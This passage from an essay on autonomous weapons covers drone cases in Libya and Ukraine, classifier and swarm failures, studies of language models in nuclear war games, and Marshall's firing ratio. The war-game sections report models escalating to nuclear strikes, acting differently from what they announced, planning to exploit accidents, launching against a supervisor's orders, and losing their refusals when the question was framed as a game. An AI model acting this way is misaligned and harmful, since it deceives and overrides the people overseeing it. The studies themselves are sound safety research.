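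Removing people from the decision may also change how armies think about killing. According to *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, and official authorisation and routine make this worse, weakening moral restraint. This challenges Arkin's assumption that unemotional weapons would leave an army otherwise unchanged. The claim is difficult to test, however, and the Iraq survey suggests that anger weakens restraint too.

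### Decisions made in advance

A later proposal tries to keep the human decision but move it to before the mission, when people have time to think. In a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) suggests that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before sending out an autonomous weapon, modeled on the advance care directives that patients write for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down fast battles and speeding up slow patrols. The directive would record the permitted missions, the expected terrain and weather, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what.

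Arkin's governor uses general prohibitions for every mission, while a directive covers one kind of machine in one kind of operation and carries a commander's name. The directive therefore does more to settle who is responsible. It could also replace a military-necessity score with reasons that a court could judge by the "reasonable military commander" standard, which international case law already uses. Devitt does not promote any particular weapon and leaves the legal requirements to each state.

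Whoever writes the directive still has to anticipate the battle. In Devitt's scheme, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, so like any other specification, the directive can fail in situations nobody foresaw. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel on patrol passes a stranded boat full of civilians, and helping them would reveal its position. The ethical governor has no rule for this because it only examines attacks. Devitt also warns that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much of the evidence does not link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. And in medicine, the patient's family and doctors can at least discuss what the document meant.

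## Drones that pick targets without a radio link: Libya and Ukraine, 2020–2026

Arkin's governor was never used outside simulation, but by 2020 a Turkish company was advertising a small drone with an autonomous mode. Both sides in Ukraine have since tested drones that choose their own targets. Jamming is the main reason armies have moved toward such drones.

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands in return. A jammer drowns out both with noise on the same frequencies. The power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer beside its target, and pilot and jammer transmit equally strongly across open ground, the noise reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the commands. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s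 War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, calls jamming the main driver of drone development in Ukraine and attributes 70 to 80 per cent of casualties there to drones.

A drone can avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* notes that jammers cannot affect the cable. But a cable can snag, and its length limits the drone's range. Alternatively, software on the drone can take over the pilot's final task. If such a drone loses contact with the pilot, it can abort, carry on towards a target the pilot has already chosen, or look for a target itself. The last option is the rule that made Hamilton's fictional drone dangerous, because losing contact leaves the drone free to fire.

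### What the software does

Detection software draws boxes around objects in each frame from the drone's camera, and a classifier gives each box a probability for categories such as "tank" or "truck". A tracker matches the boxes from one frame to the next so that the drone keeps following the same truck. Guidance software then steers the drone to keep that box in the centre of the picture until the drone hits the truck. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies developing such functions as separate software that works on many kinds of drone.

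Until recently, both armies used this software at scale only after an operator had picked the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. A programmer can make the drone autonomous by letting the program pick the box with the highest score. Nobody can see this small code change from outside, so every report of an autonomous attack is hard to check.

### Libya, 2020

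The first widely reported case came from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord began an offensive against commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that explodes close to its target. The panel said users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

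The panel did not write that any Kargu-2 had chosen a person to attack or killed anybody. News reports quoted its phrase "significant casualties" as if it described the troops, but in the panel's text it describes Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Trimble, in *UN*, attributes the claim about autonomy to a single confidential source, but the footnote he seems to mean follows a later sentence about jamming. For the section as a whole, the panel listed confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published analyses and social media, and nobody outside the panel can tell which of these supports that claim. There is also no sign that enemy jamming forced the choice of an autonomous weapon, since the jamming the panel described targeted Haftar's drones.

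The head of STM, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied the story. EurAsian Times quotes him as saying that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes, and that the drone is autonomous only in navigating and in telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. STM had advertised the drone's machine learning as a way to "effectively respond" against vehicles and people, which is hard to reconcile with his denial. Guleryuz was also describing the product in general, and may not have known how each user in Libya had set it up.

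*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case by Rešlová, reprints the views of two specialists. In Zachary Kallenborn's view, the panel "heavily implies" autonomous attacks. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that missiles and howitzers had also struck in the same fighting. There is good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya, but the evidence that any of them attacked without a person's approval is weak.

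### Russia's V2U, from 2025

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition used near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone can search for and select targets on its own. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robotics. To navigate despite satellite jamming, it compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*.

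Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system (Bondar, 2026). Her reasons were that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in the V2U drones they examined, and that the drones appeared to select targets independently in battle. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a two-way mobile-data link, and United24 Media says that an operator can take over through a Ukrainian SIM card. Russia may have built more than one version, or the V2U may choose its own targets only when it has no connection.

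This is better evidence than anything from Libya, because specialists have taken the drones apart. But finding a computer that could select targets does not prove that it did, and nearly all the information comes from one side in the war.

### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 a report appeared of a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near the town of Chasiv Yar, cut their communications link as part of the test, and used onboard AI to find and attack targets. A second commentary in Small Wars Journal adds that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and that two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

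The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed his account. If he is right, this would be the first reported autonomous killing of soldiers by machines that recognised them with AI. He was describing a breach of Ukraine's rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that is some reason to believe him. But he wants the rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so the story also promotes his work, and his account alone is weak evidence.

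If a drone is ordered to destroy everything in an area, its programmer does not have to make it distinguish soldiers from civilians. The order matches the commander's intent only if every person and object there is a lawful target, and it does not protect wounded soldiers or residents who have stayed behind.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a building beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the New York Times account. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators had sent the drone to that station, that its software had learned to recognise propane tanks, and that it failed to avoid the building on its way to them.

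The drone was a Molniya, a cheap type that Russia builds in large numbers. According to Meduza, investigators think it flew without a pilot because it was one of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals, and the Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator. They also found a Jetson Orin computer containing unencrypted terrain photographs and code for the kinds of objects the drone was to attack. The code is the strongest evidence, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route.

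Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported on 3 July, before the strike, that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no antenna. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made them. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the interpretation of its code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, if the findings hold up. It is the best documented of the four cases, though the evidence still comes from one side.

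It is less clear that the drone's choice of target was to blame. As far as anyone can tell, the classifier was searching for what its makers intended, and the error was in steering. People had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone might have killed more people nearby if it had reached the propane. The weapon might count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, if the tanks at one station are a specific group of targets that an operator selected.

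### Hitting the wrong thing while working as built

The Red Cross calls the pattern that triggers an autonomous weapon a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. Even an accurate profile can be a poor guide to what an army is allowed to attack. For example, a network that detects propane tanks perfectly will detect one that heats a school as readily as one that supplies a barracks.

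A classifier can also learn a shortcut, a feature that separates the training pictures but has little to do with the object itself. Suppose engineers take their pictures of military trucks from drone footage of the front and those of civilian trucks from city streets. Nearly all the military trucks have anti-drone netting, and none of the civilian ones do. The network can sort the pictures almost perfectly by looking for nets, and it will pass a test on held-back pictures from the same collection. If drivers evacuating villagers near the front then hang nets on their vans, a drone using this network will attack them.

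Other errors come from things the network has never seen. Many classifiers turn a raw score *z* for each category into a probability with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

in which only the differences between scores matter. Take four categories: tank, truck, person and background. A real army truck might score 9 for "truck" and 4 for each of the others, which gives a probability of 98 per cent. A crop sprayer, unlike anything in the training set, might score 2 for "truck" and −3 for the others. That is weak evidence for a truck and weaker evidence for everything else, and the formula again gives 98 per cent. A cautious threshold does not help, because the number cannot distinguish "certainly a truck" from "like nothing I know, but most like a truck".

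Smoke and camouflage also interfere with tracking. If a tank drives into smoke and a bus comes out on the same heading, a tracker that relies mainly on position may follow the bus.

Kallenborn warned that such systems might mistake a child for a soldier, and cited a study in which altering one pixel changed a machine-vision system's answer. He also said that how often such errors happen in real use was an open question. It is still open, and none of the reports from Libya or Ukraine includes an error rate.

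Surrender is even harder to detect. The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), thinks software could detect a dropped weapon. But it could miss a man who is unconscious or bleeding internally, and some people cannot get rid of their weapon. He adds that knowingly sending out a drone that cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a war crime. Retreating troops, like those in Libya, are likely to include many wounded.

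### The formation that has scattered

Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. This example also shows how an order can go out of date while the drones carry it out exactly as given.

Suppose the scouts saw ten tanks in a square kilometre of farmland that also holds two civilian vehicles, and that the drones' classifier recognises 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If the tanks are still there, the swarm will on average mark nine tanks and 0.02 civilian vehicles, or about one wrong target in 450.

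If the tanks have scattered at 30 kilometres per hour for twenty minutes, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that searches all of it will mark the same nine tanks, but also about six of the 628 civilian vehicles. Two in five of its targets are now civilian, although the classifier is as good as before. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so after forty minutes it would be four times as large.

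A person watching the video would probably call the swarm back, but nobody can when the radio link is jammed. Limiting the search to a fixed area of one square kilometre would prevent nearly all the harm, but the swarm would very likely find nothing. Its designers have to accept that failure in advance, and an army that has just used up ten drones on an empty field will be tempted to enlarge the area next time.

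### Swarms

Drones that work together add another problem, because the group's behaviour can be hard to predict. The Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone, such as ants building underground structures. Bondar reports that V2Us appear to coordinate using visual markings, which would let them fly as a group without radio.

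Suppose each of ten drones attacks when its classifier is at least 90 per cent sure of a target, but needs only 60 per cent if a neighbour is already diving, since a diving neighbour usually means a real target. The drones pass a barn. Nine rate it 70 per cent likely to be an armoured vehicle and would leave it alone, but the tenth catches a glare off the roof, rates it 91 per cent and dives. The others now need only 60 per cent, so all ten hit the barn. Tests on single drones would have recorded one mistake in ten, but would not have shown that the mistakes would happen together. The Patriot's ghost tracks similarly appeared only when several radars worked side by side.

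In the same Lieber Institute article, the researcher Daniel Trusilo also makes the opposite point, that a swarm can be more reliable overall even though its individual drones are less predictable. Nobody may know which drone will hit which tank, yet the swarm may destroy a column of tanks more dependably than ten separately piloted drones would, partly because the defenders can't predict it either. But reliability in this sense measures whether the swarm achieves its commander's objective. If a bus is stuck behind the last tank, its passengers' safety depends on what the nearest drone does.

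### Weapons that keep learning

Every system described so far was presumably static, meaning that its network did not change in flight. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts these with continual learning systems, which keep updating from new data after deployment, and notes that the incidents in Ukraine did not involve any. A certificate shows that a system met certain requirements under certain conditions on a certain date, so it no longer describes the weapon if the network changes afterwards.

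Frequent updates on the ground already cause a milder version of this. The trade site iHLS reports that Russia tests 20 to 50 V2Us a day and updates their software weekly, so each version makes 140 to 350 flights before the next replaces it. By the rule of three over *n* from Section 1, even a week of flawless, fully checked flights would rule out only wrongful-attack rates above roughly 1 to 2 per cent. Engineers could and should rerun an old set of test pictures on every new version, because training on new pictures changes the same internal numbers that store what the network learned before, and a single week's update can make it better at recognising tanks but worse at recognising tractors.

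Learning on board would remove even that check. After a month, each of a thousand drones could be running a different network. The drones might also learn the wrong things. A loitering munition destroys itself in its attack and cannot see what it hit, so the survivors would have to learn from guesses about earlier strikes or from their own confident classifications, which would turn old mistakes into training data. An enemy could exploit this by carrying ammunition in bread vans for two weeks, so that the drones learn to attack bread vans.

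There is still a case for adaptation, because a frozen network becomes outdated during a long war and makes mistakes too. Updating the network at a base, where people can test it before the next flight, keeps much of the benefit.

### The case for letting the drone finish

Defenders of these weapons first argue that they waste fewer drones. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar says that AI-assisted systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which raises the success rate from about 12 per cent to at least 50. Fewer drones crashing elsewhere means fewer explosions among bystanders. Pilots are also harder for the enemy to find and kill if they don't have to keep transmitting until impact.

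These gains are large, but most come from software that keeps tracking a target after a person has chosen it. The number of drones used per target measures how well the guidance works, but not how often a drone would choose the wrong target on its own. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reported that Bondar herself said at a webinar that technology for flying with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

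Nasu proposes confining the drone to areas where commanders expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to make sure of it. This almost removes the need to tell civilians from soldiers, so his defence does not depend on a good classifier. The commander remains responsible, as with any weapon. Nasu also asks why a drone that picks out individual fighters should be less humane than long-range artillery, which kills many people at once and cannot recognise a surrender either. That argument is hard to rebut for a trench line with no villages nearby.

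The Red Cross agrees with Nasu about limits on area, duration and types of target, and said in 2021 that most existing autonomous weapons already operated within them. Unlike Nasu, it wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as the Kargu-2 is designed to do. Its reasons are partly ethical and partly practical. A tank remains a military target whatever its crew does, but a soldier can be wounded and become legally protected within seconds.

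Limits on where and when a drone can attack bound the damage from all the failures above and from those nobody has foreseen, which no improvement to a classifier can do. But a drone that navigates by matching photographs may misjudge its position, for example after snowfall or heavy shelling, and fail to detect that it has left the permitted area. The limits also protect civilians only if the people who set them want to protect civilians. In Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right, the operators had limited the drone to a single petrol station.

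## Language models in simulated crises

The operators who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia gave it a place and, it seems, a type of object to hit. A language model receives its goal in ordinary language. Researchers have studied how models pursue such goals by having them play national leaders in war games, exercises in which players act out a conflict and an umpire works out the consequences. The models' decisions range from trade talks to nuclear war, but a goal such as "protect your country's interests" still leaves out most of what its author would want.

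### How the game works

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, invented eight countries named after colours and had a separate copy of the same model run each one. Each copy received a prompt saying that it made military and foreign-policy decisions for its country and that its actions would have real-world consequences. It also received a description of every country. Orange, for example, wants its historic borders back "by all available means, including military interventions".

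Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented one day. On each turn a model wrote its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ranged from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. It could also send any number of messages. A separate model summarised the consequences, and all eight countries received the summary before the next turn.

The researchers sorted the actions into six grades of severity and gave grade *x* a score of 2ˣ − 4, which they never showed to the models. The scores are −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A country's escalation score for a day is the sum of its actions' scores. It therefore takes 30 de-escalating actions, or ten days of only such actions, to offset one nuclear strike.

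All five models escalated at the start, even in a neutral scenario where nobody had attacked anybody, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated the most, with its average escalation score rising from about 10 to 26. All the models also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Violence was rare. In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, or about one strike per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm launched about 20 per game.

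The escalation score is a rough measure because it adds up a model's actions. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without committing any violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite committing several, including a few nuclear strikes. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

GPT-3.5, playing Red, justified one nuclear attack with reasoning familiar from Cold War strategy. It wrote that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons, and that a strike would remove the threat and make Red dominant in the region. The base version of GPT-4 gave odder reasons. It explained one attack with "We have it! Let's use it" and another with "I just want to have peace in the world", and on one turn it wrote out the opening of *Star Wars* instead of a plan. Rivera and colleagues warn that such statements are probably a poor guide to why a model chose an action.

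### Models and human experts

Those results have no human baseline, so it is hard to know whether people would have been calmer. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams and asked each team to advise the American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. Three GPT models played the same game, each simulating the discussion of a six-person team.

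In the first move, the teams set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they had to choose what to do after the president had used the weapon and it had misfired, causing casualties among Chinese militia crews. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

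The models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon find targets. A clearer difference appeared in games that began with de-escalation, where 65 per cent of human teams turned to aggressive actions in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The human figure could be off by 15 points either way, so the difference is suggestive at best.

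In the simulated discussions, the advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". An officer who asked such a model for a debate among advisers would therefore get little disagreement. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to what the team did.

In one test, researchers added the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's prompt, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. The model chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often with this list than without it. It may not have misread the list, since shooting first can protect a crew, and protecting the crew was the first priority. But a president who had asked for restraint would probably be surprised that the instructions led to more shooting.

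### Nuclear crises with newer models

By 2026 the models were far more capable. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games between two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

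The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne had numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. They saw only the descriptions, not the numbers. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the program moved the choice up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached rung 450, a tactical nuclear strike, or higher. Payne counts all 20 as games with nuclear use, but rungs 850 and 950 are threats, so a few may have involved no nuclear explosion. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated strikes or threats that GPT-5.2 had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

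The models' written reasons were mostly about credibility. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that it could not risk appearing weak. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini described its own unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets even as it escalated.

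GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline, going from seeming restrained to seeming reckless. In games without a deadline, its median highest rung was 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, its median was 900, and it won six games out of eight.

The game's rules explain part of this. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Strategic threats moved little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made the first use more valuable. This scoring rewarded the behaviour that later alarmed people, as did the damage formula that favoured head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

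The wording of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could finish preparing its strike, and in another "all options must be considered". Both scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of the deadline on GPT-5.2 can't be separated from the effect of the alarming text, as Payne acknowledges. Still, the scoring was the same in the games without deadlines, where GPT-5.2 held back and lost, so the rules can't fully explain the change.

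Models released between those in the 2024 studies and those in Payne's have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. In the study's simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, which is the closest these games come to Hamilton's story of a drone that ignored its operator's veto. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

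### How much the wording matters

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the game to a single decision. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, on its last move against Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. The prompt describes Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and never mentions civilians. In one version, Alpha is far enough ahead to win without a nuclear strike, so launching one would gain it almost nothing.

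In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English, launches rose to 93 per cent. When the added instruction was to write in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. In the original English runs, the model launched once in the 13 cases where its reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians" or "genocide", and 11 times in the other 17. This doesn't prove the moral words caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

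Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. GPT-5.2 was one of them, at 93 to 100 per cent.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave a different picture of GPT-5.2. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, each with five possible answers ranging from no escalation to nuclear use, and eight models answered every version of every scenario five times. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but all of them, including GPT-5.2, recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent.

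GPT-5.2 almost never used nuclear weapons in one study and almost always did in another, while in Payne's games it depended on the scenario. These results differ because the studies varied in whether a launch guaranteed victory, what the prompt left out, and whether the options included a sensible alternative. A statement such as "this model would use nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time" means very little without the prompt that produced it.

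The models' answers also varied when the scenario stayed the same. In the crisis scenarios, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For GLM, the Chinese model with the highest rate of nuclear answers, that share was 34 per cent. If GLM had picked nuclear options at random 23 per cent of the time, whatever the scenario, it would have given such mixed answers on about 73 per cent of prompts (1 − 0.77⁵ − 0.23⁵). The much lower actual share shows that the scenario influenced its answers, but a staff officer who asked the same question twice would often get contradictory advice.

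The country a model advised affected its rate of nuclear answers more than dramatic sentences did. The average rate was 10 per cent when the model advised the United States and 31 per cent when it advised North Korea. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike added between 4 and 8 percentage points for three models and made no significant difference to the others. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be reasonable, because real nuclear doctrines differ.

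To test the effect of offering a fixed list of options, the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to the crisis scenarios. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives they proposed usually combined listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of 40 involved nuclear weapons.

### From a game to a war

A model may launch missiles in a game because the aim of a game is to win. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and so presented the decision as a move in a board game. Because this framing removed one of the models' restraints, the launch rates are a poor forecast of what a model would say to a real president. They do show how easily a change of framing can remove that restraint, whether or not the person asking intends it.

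Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may also have picked up this bias from their training texts. They did not test this idea.

Rivera and colleagues added a sentence telling the models that no human lives were at stake. This should have made the models more violent if they were violent only because they took the situation for a game. But the average escalation score did not change significantly, and GPT-3.5 may even have taken fewer severe actions.

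The most obvious objection to these studies is that no government has said it would let a language model decide on war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting a model make such decisions.

A model can still influence a decision that a person makes. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attack plans to soldiers, and that several work with leading AI companies. Armies also use AI decision aids to choose targets. If a model drafts three options for a general and one is a nuclear threat, the general has to consider that threat even if no human adviser would have suggested it. Models in Jensen's study suggested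 nuclear threats far more readily than they recommended using nuclear weapons, so threats are the more likely problem for a staff that relies on models.

### Escalation through speed

Automated forces can also escalate a conflict when neither side has given its machines an aggressive goal. Suppose two navies let software return fire, and both program it to answer an attack with equal force. If each side's sensors overestimate attacks by 10 per cent, every reply will be 10 per cent stronger than the attack it answers.

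If each reply uses 10 per cent more force than the last, people who take five minutes over each one will reply twice in ten minutes, and the force will grow by 21 per cent. Software that replies every 30 seconds will reply 20 times, and the force will grow to 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 times its original level. Leaders who need ten minutes to reach a telephone would find a battle nearly seven times as intense as the one they had heard about. Neither government would have wanted this, even though both systems had followed their rules.

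A cautious rule on one side may not prevent escalation. If one navy's software answers with 10 per cent less force than it receives and the other's with 25 per cent more, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.25, or 1.125. After 20 replies the force has more than tripled. Neither side's designers can test for this on their own, because the outcome depends on the enemy's rule, which is secret. It would help if the software could return fire only up to a fixed level and then had to wait for a person. But a side may lose ships while it waits, so commanders have a reason to set that level high.

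RAND, an American research organisation, saw escalation of this kind in a war game. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page against such weapons, quotes RAND's finding that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The page also cites a warning from the U.S. National Security Commission on AI that automation would leave less time to calm a crisis. One war game can show that a spiral is possible, but not how likely it is. The arithmetic above also leaves out much that would slow a real battle, such as running out of missiles.

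Time matters because it lets people discover that an attack was a mistake, as officers have done in real nuclear alarms. In Payne's games, 86 per cent of matches included at least one accidental escalation. The side responsible could have said publicly that it was an accident, but some models planned to exploit it instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window.

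## When people hesitate to kill: Marshall's firing ratio, Petrov and the USS Vincennes

None of the language models in Payne's nuclear games ever chose a concession, even when they were losing badly. Many people think humans are different because most of us are deeply reluctant to kill. They believe this reluctance holds down the death toll of every war, and that an army would lose it by replacing its soldiers with machines. The usual evidence is a 1947 claim by Marshall, an American journalist and army historian, that most riflemen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy.

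### Marshall's firing ratio

S.L.A. Marshall interviewed American infantrymen in groups after battle. In his book *Men Against Fire* he asserted that no more than a fifth of the men in a unit, and generally as few as 15 per cent, ever fired their weapons, according to American Heritage. Other versions of the figure go up to 25 per cent, and Jordan (2002), who studied firing ratios in the Korean War, notes that Marshall gave a figure of 30 per cent for one airborne battalion. Marshall blamed an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man", which he believed soldiers had felt in every war, but he thought men who operated machine guns and other crew weapons fired reliably.

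Dave Grossman, a former U.S. Army Ranger and military psychologist, built on this claim in *On Killing*. He argues that the right training can raise the share of soldiers who fire to almost 100 per cent, and that only a handful will fire without it. *Killing for Their Country* (Engen, 2023) reports that the FBI Academy made *On Killing* required reading and West Point put it on the curriculum.

If Marshall was right, a hundred armed robots would do five times as much shooting as a hundred riflemen. But the reluctance he described would be a poor safeguard for civilians, because it stopped men from firing even at armed enemies who were trying to kill them. It would reduce wrongful deaths only by reducing all deaths. An army would also see it as a defect and try to train it out of soldiers, as the U.S. Army did.

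### What the records show

Marshall's figure is probably not real. Spiller (1988), of the Army's own Combat Studies Institute, examined Marshall's career in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. Marshall had hinted that he had commanded infantry in combat, but his service file shows no such command. He also said he had interviewed more than 600 rifle companies. Using Marshall's own estimate of how long one interview took, Spiller calculated that 600 would have kept him busy until well after the war ended. The captain who accompanied Marshall in Europe could not recall him ever asking who had fired.

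Marshall did hold interviews. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, published the memories of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall in Korea in 1953. Brennan watched him sit in sandbag bunkers with about half a dozen tired soldiers, ask open questions for an hour or two, and jot a few notes on a pad. Brennan thought this was an effective way to reconstruct a fight. But firing came up only in passing, and Marshall did not ask every man about it. He claimed to have filled about 800 notebooks, but archivists have only a few, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous firing ratio "was probably a guess".

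Marshall had also seen evidence against it. On Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, his first assignment as a combat historian, he watched nervous, inexperienced troops shoot at anything that moved. He wrote in his memoirs that he left this out of his reporting because he already believed too little firing was the more serious problem.

The best independent test comes from Canada, whose infantry fought the same enemy in Europe with similar equipment. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, used questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed about their battles. The officers answered within a few weeks of leaving combat, for readers inside the army, according to *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), Book and Sword's review of Engen's book on the subject. None of the 161 officers complained that his men fired too little, and many thought they fired too much. If those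 officers were a fair sample, the rule of three puts the share who would have made that complaint below about 2 per cent.

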